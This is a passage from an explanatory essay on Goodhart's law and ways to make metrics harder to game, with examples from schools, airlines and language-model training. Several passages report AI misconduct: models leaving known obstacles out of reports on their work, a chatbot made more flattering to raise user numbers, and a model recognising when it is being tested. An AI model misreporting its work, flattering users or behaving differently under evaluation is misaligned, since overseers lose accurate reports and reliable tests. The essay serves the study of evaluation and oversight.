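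Replacing the proxy makes more sense when people or models have learned to raise it without advancing the objective, as when people start farming snakes to collect a bounty on them. A new proxy has no track record, so the team should at first assume a higher risk and check it more often.

Repairing the training signal may not be enough if the organisation still pursues a faulty measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. A more flattering chatbot might well have helped to reach that goal.

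The tests can also become less reliable between a stop and the next attempt. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. According to the findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Similar dishonesty had contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so regards similar scores as a sign of decline.

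### Hiding, randomising and rotating metrics

A team can also try to make its metrics harder to exploit. Manheim reviews several ways to do this, giving reasons and examples but no measurements of how well each works.

People cannot game a metric they do not know about, but they gradually work it out from who gets rewarded. Secrecy therefore works best for a measure that is used once and then changed, like the questions in an exam. It can also seem unfair. A language model cannot overhear which test its developers use, but they can still fit it to a hidden test by redesigning it repeatedly.

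Choosing a proxy at random reduces the benefit of gaming any one of them. Suppose an authority could judge a school on any of five exams, and a trick adds 10 points on just one of them. If the authority picks an exam at random, the trick is worth 2 points on average, while real understanding keeps its full value. Averaging all five exams would have the same effect but cost five times as much to run. However, a good school may be unlucky in the draw. For a language model, using a randomly chosen reward model at each of many training steps is roughly the same as training on their average, so randomising offers little protection beyond having several reward models.

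If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and sport count for nothing. Diversifying the score with even a crude measure of those subjects reduces the pressure to drop them. But Manheim points out that more exams take up more teaching time and do not help if pupils cheat.

An evaluator who chooses the metric after seeing the results can discard any measure that people have gamed, but could also use that freedom to favour friends. Manheim suggests announcing the possible measures in advance and letting someone uninvolved decide which to drop.

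A fixed target, like the threshold bonus for teachers, removes the reason to push further once it is met. But a limit can itself become a target. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A stopping rule could have the same effect. If a company allows new features to slow its app by up to 5 per cent, its teams may come to treat the 5 per cent as theirs to use.

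Replacing metrics regularly makes it harder to decide when to stop, because a team can see a decline only if it keeps using the same measure. Using the old and new measures side by side for a few readings reduces this problem. A commenter on Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* argues that a metric provides no new information once it stops improving and should then be replaced. That may be right for a target, but a measure used as a check can be worth keeping even if it doesn't change for years, because it can still warn of a problem.

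### A dashboard that breaks in a useful way

Dan Davies asks, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, whether a set of measures could at least "break down in easily diagnosable ways". He recommends having redundant measures, retiring them regularly and using them to trigger a close investigation instead of drastic action. The earlier calculation supports this when investigating takes little effort. Davies also thinks that needing such measures is a sign that managers do not trust the people they manage. He would prefer to agree on the desired output and the available resources, then leave people to get on with it, but admits that hardly anyone can do this.

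Measuring the same thing in several ways makes a failure easier to diagnose if each measure is vulnerable to different tricks. Suppose the school compares its official exam with three other measures that it gives to a sample of its pupils.

| Official exam | New questions, same format | Another board's exam | Interviews | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Pupils have memorised particular questions |
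| Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Pupils have practised one exam's format |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat | Pupils have become better at written exams |
| Up | Up | Up | Up | Pupils understand more, or all four measures share a fault |

Each of the first three patterns suggests a different remedy. New questions would deal with memorised answers, for example, but would not help if pupils have only become better at written exams. The fourth pattern is harder to interpret, and the school would need other evidence, such as how well its former pupils cope with mathematics at their next school.
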